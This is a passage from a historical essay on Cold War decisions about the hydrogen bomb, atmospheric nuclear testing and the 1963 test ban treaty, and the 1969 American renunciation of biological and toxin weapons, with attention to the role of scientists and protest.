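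Supporters of the bomb could reach Truman without going through the Commission's advisers. Strauss wrote to him directly, arguing that moral objections would not stop the Soviet government. McMahon pressed him from Congress. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed renouncing the weapon and argued that the country could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly on it. Johnson sent their paper straight to the president. These officials also had the support of a scientist, Teller, who thought the bomb was feasible and urgent.

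Truman met his three advisers on 31 January 1950. Officials later recalled that the meeting lasted about seven minutes and that he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. The advisers said yes. That day he announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

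Truman's written order, a letter to Lilienthal, sounded more cautious because it told the Commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible (Truman 1950). A passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* shows that his advisers had considered whether such a program would prejudge the larger decisions to come. The worry was reasonable, because the same letter ordered work on the bomb's ordnance and on the means of carrying it to proceed at the same time, as Foster points out in a Defense Department memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

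The Fuchs case probably had more influence on later decisions than on the January one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and attended a 1946 conference there on the Super, confessed in Britain in late January to spying for the Soviet Union. The public learned of his arrest on 3 February, three days after Truman's announcement. Later that month the Joint Chiefs asked for an all-out program, and Truman approved one in March.

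### A "technically sweet" design

The committee's technical doubts were well founded. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that Teller's design needed far more tritium than expected and would probably fail anyway. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), written seven months after Truman's order, still left open whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible.

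Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around the problem. Radiation from a fission bomb would first compress a separate container of fusion fuel, rather than merely heat the fuel. Compressed fuel burns much more readily and needs little extra tritium. In November 1952 the United States tested the principle with an explosion about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

At his 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer called the 1949 hydrogen bomb program "a tortured thing", which people could argue against even if the weapon might have been possible. He said the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He meant that its elegance had settled the technical dispute, leaving only the question of what to do with the bomb once the country had it. He thought scientists generally build such things first and argue about them afterwards, as many of Rotblat's colleagues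 had done.

The moral case in the 1949 report did not depend on the hydrogen bomb being difficult to build. If the weapon threatened humanity, a workable design increased the danger. Oppenheimer's change of position suggests that technical doubt had mattered more to the opposition than the two statements indicated.

### The defenders' case

Soviet scientists had already been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1946, and in 1948 a new group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov joined the effort. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a two-stage bomb in November 1955. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. This evidence counts heavily against Oppenheimer's prediction, made to Alvarez during the October meeting, that the Soviets would not build the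 bomb if the Americans did not.

The committee's other claim, that atomic bombs were deterrent enough, holds up better. The 1953 Soviet bomb had a force of about 400 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), less than that of a pure fission bomb the Americans had tested nine months earlier. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), York, a former head of an American weapons laboratory, judged the committee's advice basically correct. But Truman did not have York's hindsight, and the Soviet atomic test had just shown how little American officials knew about Soviet progress.

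### Content, timing and power

The scientists' case failed partly because of its content. Acheson reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Fermi and Rabi had a better answer than the majority, a conditional pledge with a way to detect cheating, but the government never proposed it to Moscow.

In 1949 the hydrogen bomb had few staff to defend it and no working design or production line. On the Collingridge view, that should have been an excellent time to object. But the objection came weeks after the Soviet test, when officials wanted a response and a large nuclear weapons program was ready to supply one. The critics in 1945 had objected late, when the bomb was nearly finished and the Interim Committee had already recommended using it.

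Lack of power hurt the critics' case most. In 1945 Groves controlled their route to the president. In 1949 they had excellent access and persuaded most of the commissioners, but they could only advise, and the bomb's supporters included the armed forces and influential members of Congress. Secrecy also kept the critics from seeking public support. Conant had told the committee that whether a decision would last depended on how the country viewed the moral issue, and the members asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. Most Americans had little chance to consider the question before Truman announced his decision. A broad public campaign began only after fallout from hydrogen-bomb tests had made the weapon a danger in peacetime.

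## Fallout and the end of open-air nuclear tests, 1954 to 1963

Fallout is the radioactive material that falls to earth after a nuclear explosion. A bomb that explodes close to the ground sucks up soil or coral and coats it with the radioactive remains of split atoms. The heavier grains land within hours, mostly downwind. The finest particles can rise into the stratosphere, drift around the world and come down months or years later in rain and snow.

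Strontium-90 was the part of fallout that worried people most. It behaves chemically like calcium, so plants absorb both from the soil and cows pass both into their milk. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in people's diets, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by a St. Louis citizens' group called the Committee for Nuclear Information. Growing children need a lot of calcium to build bone, and they build strontium-90 into it as well. Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years, so it irradiates the surrounding bone and marrow for decades and can cause bone cancer or leukemia.

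### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it administered for the United Nations. The test, called Castle Bravo, had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its planners had expected 6 million tons. They had not evacuated the neighbouring islands, partly because a hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had produced little fallout nearby, as the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) explains.

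About five hours after the explosion, radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles away. Many islanders played in it and ate it, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. American forces evacuated 236 Marshallese but did not reach the people of Rongelap for two days. Officials blamed a change in the wind, but Kunkle and Ristvet, who studied the test for the Defense Department in 2013, found that the cause was the ten million tons of coral the fireball had lifted into the air.

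In April the islanders petitioned the United Nations for an end to tests in the area, or at least for precautions and compensation. American officials replied that the islanders had "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects". According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

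The fallout also reached the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard. The boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, while the Atomic Energy Commission allowed its own staff at most 3.9. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

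Secrecy had kept the critics of the hydrogen bomb from reaching the public in 1949, but it failed after Bravo. American specialists refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash on the boat contained, but Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, and its newspapers soon published the details. Fish was a staple food, and inspectors were finding radioactive tuna. Women in Tokyo's Suginami ward started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by mid-1955 about 30 million people had signed it.

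India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium by the end of April 1954. They argued that the United States was ahead, that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking an agreement, and that any political benefit would soon fade. President Eisenhower was more tempted by the idea. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes him telling his National Security Council that May, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." But the Pentagon and Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to go on testing, and Eisenhower did not overrule them for another four years.

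### The dispute over small doses

Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Caltech, became the best-known scientific opponent of testing. In the spring of 1957 he sent American scientists an appeal to stop the tests and received more than 2,000 favourable replies within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine. Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by 9,235 scientists. *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls it the largest organised political movement among scientists in a decade.

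In November 1958 Pauling estimated that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then alive, through leukemia, bone cancer and other diseases, according to Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009). For later generations, Pauling (1959) calculated that the tests up to then would eventually lead to 275,000 children born with gross defects, 850,000 stillbirths and childhood deaths, and more than two million deaths of embryos and newborns.

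Pauling's totals depended heavily on how far ahead he looked, because bomb tests also create carbon-14, which remains radioactive for thousands of years. When the Soviet Union announced a 50-megaton test in 1961, he predicted 40,000 babies with physical defects over the next few generations and another 400,000 defective or stillborn babies over 6,000 years. The larger figure averages slightly more than one a week, according to Time's *The Atom*.

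Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, and his colleague Albert Latter answered Pauling in *Life* magazine. They wrote that worldwide fallout was "as dangerous to human health as being one ounce overweight", and that a watch with a luminous dial gave its wearer far more radiation. They also suggested that small doses "may conceivably be helpful". Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. The Commission publicly denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

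Scientists disagreed about the effects of radiation doses too low to study directly. Doctors knew that large doses caused cancer. If the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero, even a tiny dose will kill some people when billions receive it, but if the body repairs all the damage below some threshold, the same dose may kill nobody. Neither side could settle the question by counting patients, because a few thousand extra cancers would be undetectable among the millions that occur anyway.

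The two sides' figures were closer than their language suggested. In *To Test or Not to Test*, Neuman (1958) reviewed a book by Teller and Latter and found that their own calculations implied about 2,000 possible cancers a year for as long as testing continued. In a world of about 2.9 billion people, that was less than one case per million, while Pauling's estimate of 15,000 deaths for each year of testing came to about five per million. Teller described the risk to one person, which was very small on either estimate, while Pauling described the total number of deaths.

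Much of the dispute was therefore about whether a government may impose a small risk on everybody. Defenders of testing compared fallout to smoking, and critics replied that smokers choose to smoke. Better estimates of the dose could not resolve that disagreement. Later evidence on the health effects favours the critics, though not their highest estimates. A 2001 study by two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, but scientists still disagree about the effects of very low doses.

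### The Baby Tooth Survey

Critics needed to show that fallout was entering people's bodies, and in August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed testing baby teeth for it. These teeth form before birth and in infancy, and they keep the strontium-90 they absorb then. Children shed them years later, so researchers can measure past exposure without taking bone from anyone.

The Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and other citizens had founded in St. Louis that April, adopted the idea in December. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and parents returned them with a tooth and some background about the child. Children who took part received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Washington University's dental school measured the strontium-90 in the teeth with a $197,454 grant from the US Public Health Service. In the spring of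 1960 the survey collected 10,000 teeth in one month.

By 1970 the survey had collected about 320,000 teeth, although the laboratory never used about 100,000 of them, according to the UNC School of Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. The best-known result is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* adds that levels in St. Louis were higher than in most other American and Canadian areas studied. The survey measured only exposure, and nobody followed the children to see whether they became ill.

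The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the test ban treaty in 1963. The dates make this unlikely. Children usually start to lose their teeth at about six, so the famous figure for those born in 1963 could not have existed until the end of the decade. The first results, which covered children born in the early 1950s, appeared in late 1961, but Eisenhower had already formally proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, though written by an admirer of the survey, claims only that the results reached Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, when Kennedy was already seeking a treaty.

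### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Eisenhower acted in 1958 for two reasons. At the end of March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which made the United States look like the obstacle to a test ban. That month a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe also gave the White House a military argument for a ban. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its lead. Unlike the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, Bethe was not asking the government to give up an advantage. The panel also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could expose most cheating, except for small underground tests.

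Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was thinking about America's reputation when he asked, at a private meeting in April, whether the country wanted better nuclear weapons "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States".

That summer scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. They examined air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not decide who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection.

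The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three powers hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on 31 October. The moratorium that followed lasted almost three years without inspectors, and none of the three tested in 1959 or 1960.

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Its military had been pressing for more tests, and a Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that the United States had tested many more weapons. Kennedy resumed underground testing within weeks of the first new Soviet explosion. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times." In October the UN General Assembly urged Moscow to cancel a planned 50-megaton test, but the Soviet Union carried it out three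 days later.

Kennedy worried more about fallout than his advisers did, but on 18 April 1962 he still approved a new series of atmospheric tests. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* quotes a memorandum of that day's meeting, which recorded that everyone except the president seemed to think "radiation in milk was no real problem". Kennedy also asked whether anyone would be able to photograph the mushroom cloud. The world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

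### Why a comprehensive ban failed

Aircraft and ground stations outside a country could detect most tests in the atmosphere, because the debris drifted across borders. Underground tests were harder to identify. An explosion first pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. But background vibration often hides this first movement unless the explosion is large or the stations are close, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* explains. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

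After underground tests in October 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were much more common than the Geneva experts had assumed, which would mean more false alarms and more inspections. Soviet negotiators correctly rejected the new figures. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes, but its work was so secret that no one found the error for years. Teller and other opponents of a ban also argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion.

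The two sides then haggled over the number of inspections each year. American officials had discussed 100 in 1959, but by the early 1960s they were asking for about 20. At the end of 1962 they wanted eight to ten, and Kennedy privately authorised a negotiator to settle for five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had usually offered three. He withdrew that offer in late 1961, then offered two or three in December 1962 and refused to go higher.

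Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise between three and five inspections would have produced a treaty. The negotiators had also failed to agree on how inspections would work. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and Eisenhower had indeed valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". In Washington, conservative senators demanded a system that nobody could cheat. Better seismographs helped distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but they could not resolve Khrushchev's objection to opening the country.

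### The Moscow treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In the letters that ended it, Kennedy and Khrushchev both called for progress on arms control. But the inspection talks failed again in January 1963, and that spring Khrushchev was still rejecting a ban that left out underground tests.

Private messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy on 10 June improved relations. Norman Cousins, an editor and peace campaigner who had met Khrushchev several times, influenced the speech and supplied some of its wording. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere again unless others did. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a treaty banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and negotiators in Moscow completed it in less than two weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union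 and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August. It did not ban underground tests, so it needed no inspectors.

Both leaders had reasons for wanting the treaty that had little to do with fallout. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and wanted above all to put pressure on China. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and could use the treaty to isolate it. He also worried that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons.

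Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. In April they had insisted that American superiority required testing "in all environments". By August they had changed their position, and their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* gives the reasons. They thought the Soviet Union was ahead in the most powerful weapons, but considered the existing American ones adequate. Large secret tests in the atmosphere would probably be detected, and small ones would gain little. The United States could withdraw at 90 days' notice. They also hoped the treaty would divide the Soviet Union further from China.

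In return for their support the Chiefs asked for four safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities ready to resume testing in the atmosphere promptly
- better means of detecting foreign tests

Kennedy's administration accepted these conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Keeping ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the arrangement in 1993.

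### Testing moves underground

The following counts come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. Open-air tests here include the few that took place underwater.

| Country | Open-air tests through 1963 | Underground tests through 1963 | Open-air tests after 1963 | Underground tests after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
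| United Kingdom | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 457 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |

All three signatories stopped testing in the open air, but together they carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before. The United States averaged about 18 tests a year from 1945 through 1963, including several years with none, and about 24 a year from 1964 until it stopped in 1992. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists about 600 tests by all countries through 1963 and more than 1,450 since.

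The end of open-air tests was a redirection, because testing moved underground and kept its main purpose. The American program was already moving underground. In 1962 the United States tested 57 weapons there and 39 in the open air, and its laboratories had been improving their underground methods, partly in case of an atmospheric ban. The change was bigger for the Soviet Union, which had tested underground only twice.

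For public health the treaty was a success. *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* cites an estimate that the total dose from open-air testing, summed over everyone exposed, was 50 times that from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. The amount of strontium-90 reaching the ground peaked in 1963 and then fell. Any pause in testing would have caused some of that decline, but without a treaty there might soon have been another series like those of 1961 and 1962. The protection was incomplete. France and China refused to sign and carried out 69 open-air tests between them after 1963, the last in 1980. Some underground explosions also leaked, and the United Nations notes that such leaks can release considerable radioactive debris.

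The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. Burr and Montford conclude that by making underground tests routine, it helped the superpowers improve their arsenals. The treaty may have held back other countries a little, since underground tests cost more. The later effort to ban underground tests took decades.

### What brought the treaty about

Protest had its clearest effect on how American leaders saw the drawbacks of testing. Eisenhower's complaint about "skunks" and Dulles's about moral isolation come from records of private meetings, which makes them better evidence than speeches. Khrushchev, too, told the Western negotiators that a ban on open-air tests met the demands of world opinion. But protest could not stop a government that had a strong reason to test, as both powers showed in 1961 and 1962.

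Measurements of contamination gave the protesters a specific harm to point to, which reached families in Missouri as well as fishermen in the Pacific. The tooth survey was only a small part of this evidence, as government agencies had been recording strontium-90 in soil and food for years. When Kennedy announced the treaty on television, he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones". His earlier worry about milk suggests that he meant it, though he also had good reason to say it to win support for the treaty.

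The missile crisis helps explain why agreement came in 1963, although the Soviet quarrel with China may matter as much. The United States and Britain had offered a similar treaty in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union quickly rejected it. Since the terms hardly changed, the change in Soviet politics must account for much of the later agreement.

It is hard to say whether fallout or detection decided what the treaty would cover, because open-air tests spread the most contamination and were also the easiest to detect. The failed talks suggest that detection mattered more, since negotiators spent almost five years trying to ban underground tests too but could not agree on inspections. Military interests also favored a ban that exempted underground tests, because the Joint Chiefs would accept a ban only if testing could continue somewhere.

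Fallout had been the campaigners' most persuasive argument against testing, but it lost much of its force once the explosions moved underground, because most people no longer had to worry about strontium-90 in their children's milk.

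## The American renunciation of germ weapons, 1968 to 1975

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks of them. No treaty required this, and no other country had promised to do the same. Nixon's decision closed down the weapons program itself, whereas the 1963 test ban had only moved nuclear testing underground. However, most of the public anger before the announcement had been about chemical weapons, which Nixon kept.

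### A secret program and a petition

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. By the 1960s scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland did much of the research, and a plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could produce the germs. The armed forces tested chemical and biological weapons at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and at sea in the Pacific. Some of the germs would kill, while others, which officials called incapacitants, would make most victims too ill to fight.

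President Roosevelt had kept gas only as a deterrent, but Eisenhower changed the policy to let a president consider using chemical or biological weapons in a general war. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) traces these changes through declassified records. Outsiders knew little about the program. In an April 1969 editorial quoted in the chronology CBW Events, the New York Times complained that since 1964 nobody had been able to find out what the program cost, because the Pentagon scattered the research money through its budget "under uninformative descriptions".

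The Vietnam War made chemical weapons controversial. American aircraft had sprayed herbicides in Vietnam since 1962, and troops had begun using tear gas. Officials defended both practices by saying that farmers and police forces used the same substances at home. Critics feared that any use of chemicals in battle would weaken the simple rule against gas that had survived the Second World War.

In December 1966, President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee recommended a public promise never to use biological weapons first. Its members had not seen, and could not think of, a scenario in which "the military value seems significant". They also warned that an attack might leave a lasting source of infection. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, passed this on and mentioned that a petition from several thousand scientists was coming. He thought the White House could handle the petition with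 "the least fuss and controversy" if Johnson had already made the promise.

On 14 February 1967, more than 5,000 scientists and physicians, including 127 members of the National Academy of Sciences, petitioned President Johnson on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleague John Edsall had organised the petition. The signers asked for a White House study of policy, an end to the use of chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam, and a promise not to start chemical or biological warfare, but they did not ask Johnson to close the biological program.

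Szilard's petition never reached Truman, but this one went straight to the White House and impressed Hornig, who received it. He told Johnson that the scientists had thought hard about the problem and were not just attacking the war. He offered the president two actions to approve, a polite acknowledgement and work on a public statement, but Johnson marked neither. The White House still circulated a draft statement in March, and the State Department accepted it with a small change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would take away options the president ought to keep. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had earlier favoured a statement but now advised against one, and Johnson never made it.

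### Sheep, trains and a leak on Okinawa

On 13 March 1968 an Air Force jet sprayed nerve agent over Dugway in an open-air test. Within days thousands of sheep were dying in Skull Valley, roughly 30 miles away. The usual estimate is about 6,000 dead, including animals that ranchers had to destroy. The Army at first denied carrying out any test that could have killed them. About a week after the test, a Utah senator released a Pentagon document that confirmed it. The Army later paid compensation without formally admitting fault.

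The sheep deaths made national news, but the Johnson administration did not change its policy. In February 1969, NBC covered them in a television report on chemical and biological weapons. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, New York, saw the report and asked the Army for a briefing. He found the answers evasive and began asking his questions in public. The Times editorial took up several of them, including whether the United States would respond to a germ attack with germ weapons.

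McCarthy also drew attention to an Army plan to send about 27,000 tons of unwanted chemical weapons across the country by train, load them onto old ships and sink them in the Atlantic. The Army called such disposals CHASE, for "cut holes and sink 'em", and had already carried out several. In May 1969 House committees held hearings on the plan and on open-air testing. The Army asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and an Academy panel recommended destroying most of the weapons on land. The Army largely agreed, though it sank one more shipload in August 1970.

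On 8 July 1969 nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, a Japanese island that the United States still governed. More than 20 Americans fell ill, but all recovered. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported the leak, and the public learned that the United States kept chemical weapons on the island. Japan was then negotiating for Okinawa's return. The Pentagon soon promised to remove the weapons, but Americans did not want them either. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records a Senate amendment that barred spending money to bring them to the United States.

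All these incidents involved chemical rather than germ weapons, but Congress restricted both. Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to the defence bill. The version that became law in November 1969 cut off money for transporting lethal agents or testing them in the open air, unless officials certified that national security required it. It also stopped the purchase of delivery systems designed for chemical or biological agents, as Mauroni explains.

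### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a review on 30 April 1969. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, writes that Laird did so because he expected criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, cited public concern when he recommended the review to Nixon, and sent out the president's order for it on 28 May. National Security Council staff later admitted that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

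The agencies had until 5 September to report, but the Pentagon was late with its part and Kissinger extended the deadline by a month. Other governments were adding to the pressure. In July Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons at the disarmament talks in Geneva, and the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger in a letter that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government still had no position, according to an entry in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the State Department's published records.

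On 30 October Kissinger questioned officials from the main agencies for an hour and a half. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that only the Joint Chiefs argued for a full biological capability, including lethal weapons. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said that a strict nuclear arms agreement might one day leave the United States facing Soviet germ weapons it could not match. He also described how an incapacitant might help American troops seize an island. When Kissinger asked whether it would kill people who were already weak, Vannoy conceded that some children, elderly people and patients with other illnesses might die.

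Kissinger set out the case against lethal germ weapons. He said a country attacked with them would be slow to recognise the attack, and if it retaliated with germs, they would take time to deliver and more time to make anyone ill. He also said nuclear weapons could already deter such an attack. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, doubted that the armed forces would choose germ weapons except in rare circumstances. Everyone present agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before it could acquire nuclear ones.

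The officials had more trouble separating defence from offence. Vannoy argued that nobody could test a vaccine or a warning device without having the weapons it was meant to stop. Others suggested that defensive research could leave out the engineering needed for mass production. Since the same laboratory might do both kinds of work, outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing. Vannoy said that without inspections on the ground the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether another country was producing germ weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed.

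Nixon's science advisers had already reached a firmer conclusion than Johnson's had. In a study finished that summer, they recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was now Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger their findings on 22 October. He urged wide publicity for a decision to end the program, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

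### Meselson's argument

Meselson had worked for the government's arms control agency in the summer of 1963 and visited Fort Detrick. He came away thinking that the low cost of germ weapons, which their advocates saw as an advantage, was a reason for the United States to avoid them. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons could already destroy any enemy, with much more predictable results. Germs would add little to its power, but could add a great deal to that of a poor country or a small group with no hope of building an atomic bomb. American research would show others what was possible, and an American arsenal would make it easier for them to justify their own.

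Like Hans Bethe's 1958 case for a nuclear test ban, this argument was based on an advantage the United States already had and might lose, so officials could accept it without putting morality ahead of military strength. According to the argument, the American program was also a cause of other countries' programs, which reversed the usual reply that a rival would develop the weapon anyway.

Meselson also knew Kissinger from Harvard. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), a celebratory account, says the two men ran into each other at an airport before Kissinger consulted Meselson. Wampler reports that Meselson gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes a September 1969 paper on the Geneva Protocol among its key documents. Meselson was thus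 partly a campaigner and partly an insider. He had organised a public petition, and two years later he could send papers privately to the official running the review.

### Why Nixon kept chemical weapons

By the time the National Security Council met on 18 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported limiting biological work to research for defence and to protect against technological surprise. Nixon opened the meeting by calling it "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge".

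General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first defended both chemical and biological weapons. He said the biological program cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that its stocks were measured in pounds, not tons. Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but would need two to three years to restart if it closed. DuBridge replied that an infection might take two weeks to appear and retaliation another two. Wheeler then gave way, saying, "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW." He would accept a small defensive research program.

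Chemical weapons had much stronger support than germ weapons. Laird had argued in August that armies used gas only against opponents who could not quickly retaliate in kind, as in Ethiopia in the 1930s and in Egypt's attacks in Yemen in the 1960s. Officials believed that the Soviet bloc had larger chemical stocks than the West. Nerve agents work quickly and do not spread from person to person, so a threat to retaliate with them was more believable.

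Laird's main worry was political. He told the council that people who opposed germ weapons tended to oppose chemical ones too, and that "we are on the verge of losing our CW capability". He wanted to renounce biological warfare and defend the chemical program separately. He had tried to stop officials from using the abbreviation CBW, which joined the two. The evening before the meeting, he had told Kissinger that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone".

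Nixon's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), began by abolishing the term CBW (chemical and biological warfare). The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter their use and to retaliate, but would not use lethal or incapacitating ones first. It would renounce all methods of biological warfare and confine its biological research to defence, which could include studying offensive methods where defence required it. Nixon would also ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which his administration maintained did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

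Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". At the council meeting he had suggested moving some research to the health department because "that relaxes the scientists". He also wanted credit for the decision, and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it.

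### Toxins

The announcement left out toxins, which are poisons that living organisms make. Toxins are chemicals that do not reproduce or spread from person to person, but the military obtained them by growing organisms. Newspapers soon reported that officials disagreed about whether Nixon had renounced toxins. He ordered another review at the end of December, and Kissinger presented him with three options.

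| Option | Main supporters |
|---|---|
| Keep the right to make and stockpile any toxin | Admiral Thomas Moorer of the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep that right only for toxins made by chemical synthesis | Kissinger, DuBridge and David Packard, Laird's deputy |
| Renounce all toxin weapons | The State Department, the arms control agency and the US Information Agency |

Nobody had yet synthesised a toxin of military interest, and Kissinger was not convinced that any would be very useful. But he feared that if the government gave up one chemical weapon, people would ask why it kept the others. Officials who wanted a full renunciation replied that keeping synthetic toxins would look like a loophole and spoil the effect of the November announcement. Meselson, who also wanted to renounce all toxins, circulated a paper on the subject in January.

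Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, and the White House announced the decision on 14 February 1970. Mauroni's collection includes the memorandum on which Nixon initialled Kissinger's draft order. Above the initials, an unknown person wrote "Option III", meaning complete renunciation. It is unclear why Nixon went further than Kissinger advised.

### Did the sheep, Meselson or low military value decide it?

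The dead sheep helped to bring about the review but cannot explain its result, because a chemical weapon killed them and the government kept its chemical weapons. Laird did not ask for a review until more than a year after the deaths, and by then a television report and a persistent congressman had revived the story. The Okinawa leak happened six weeks after Nixon ordered the review, so it cannot have been a cause, although Mauroni lists it as one. It may still have strengthened Congress's restrictions and increased Laird's fear of losing the chemical program.

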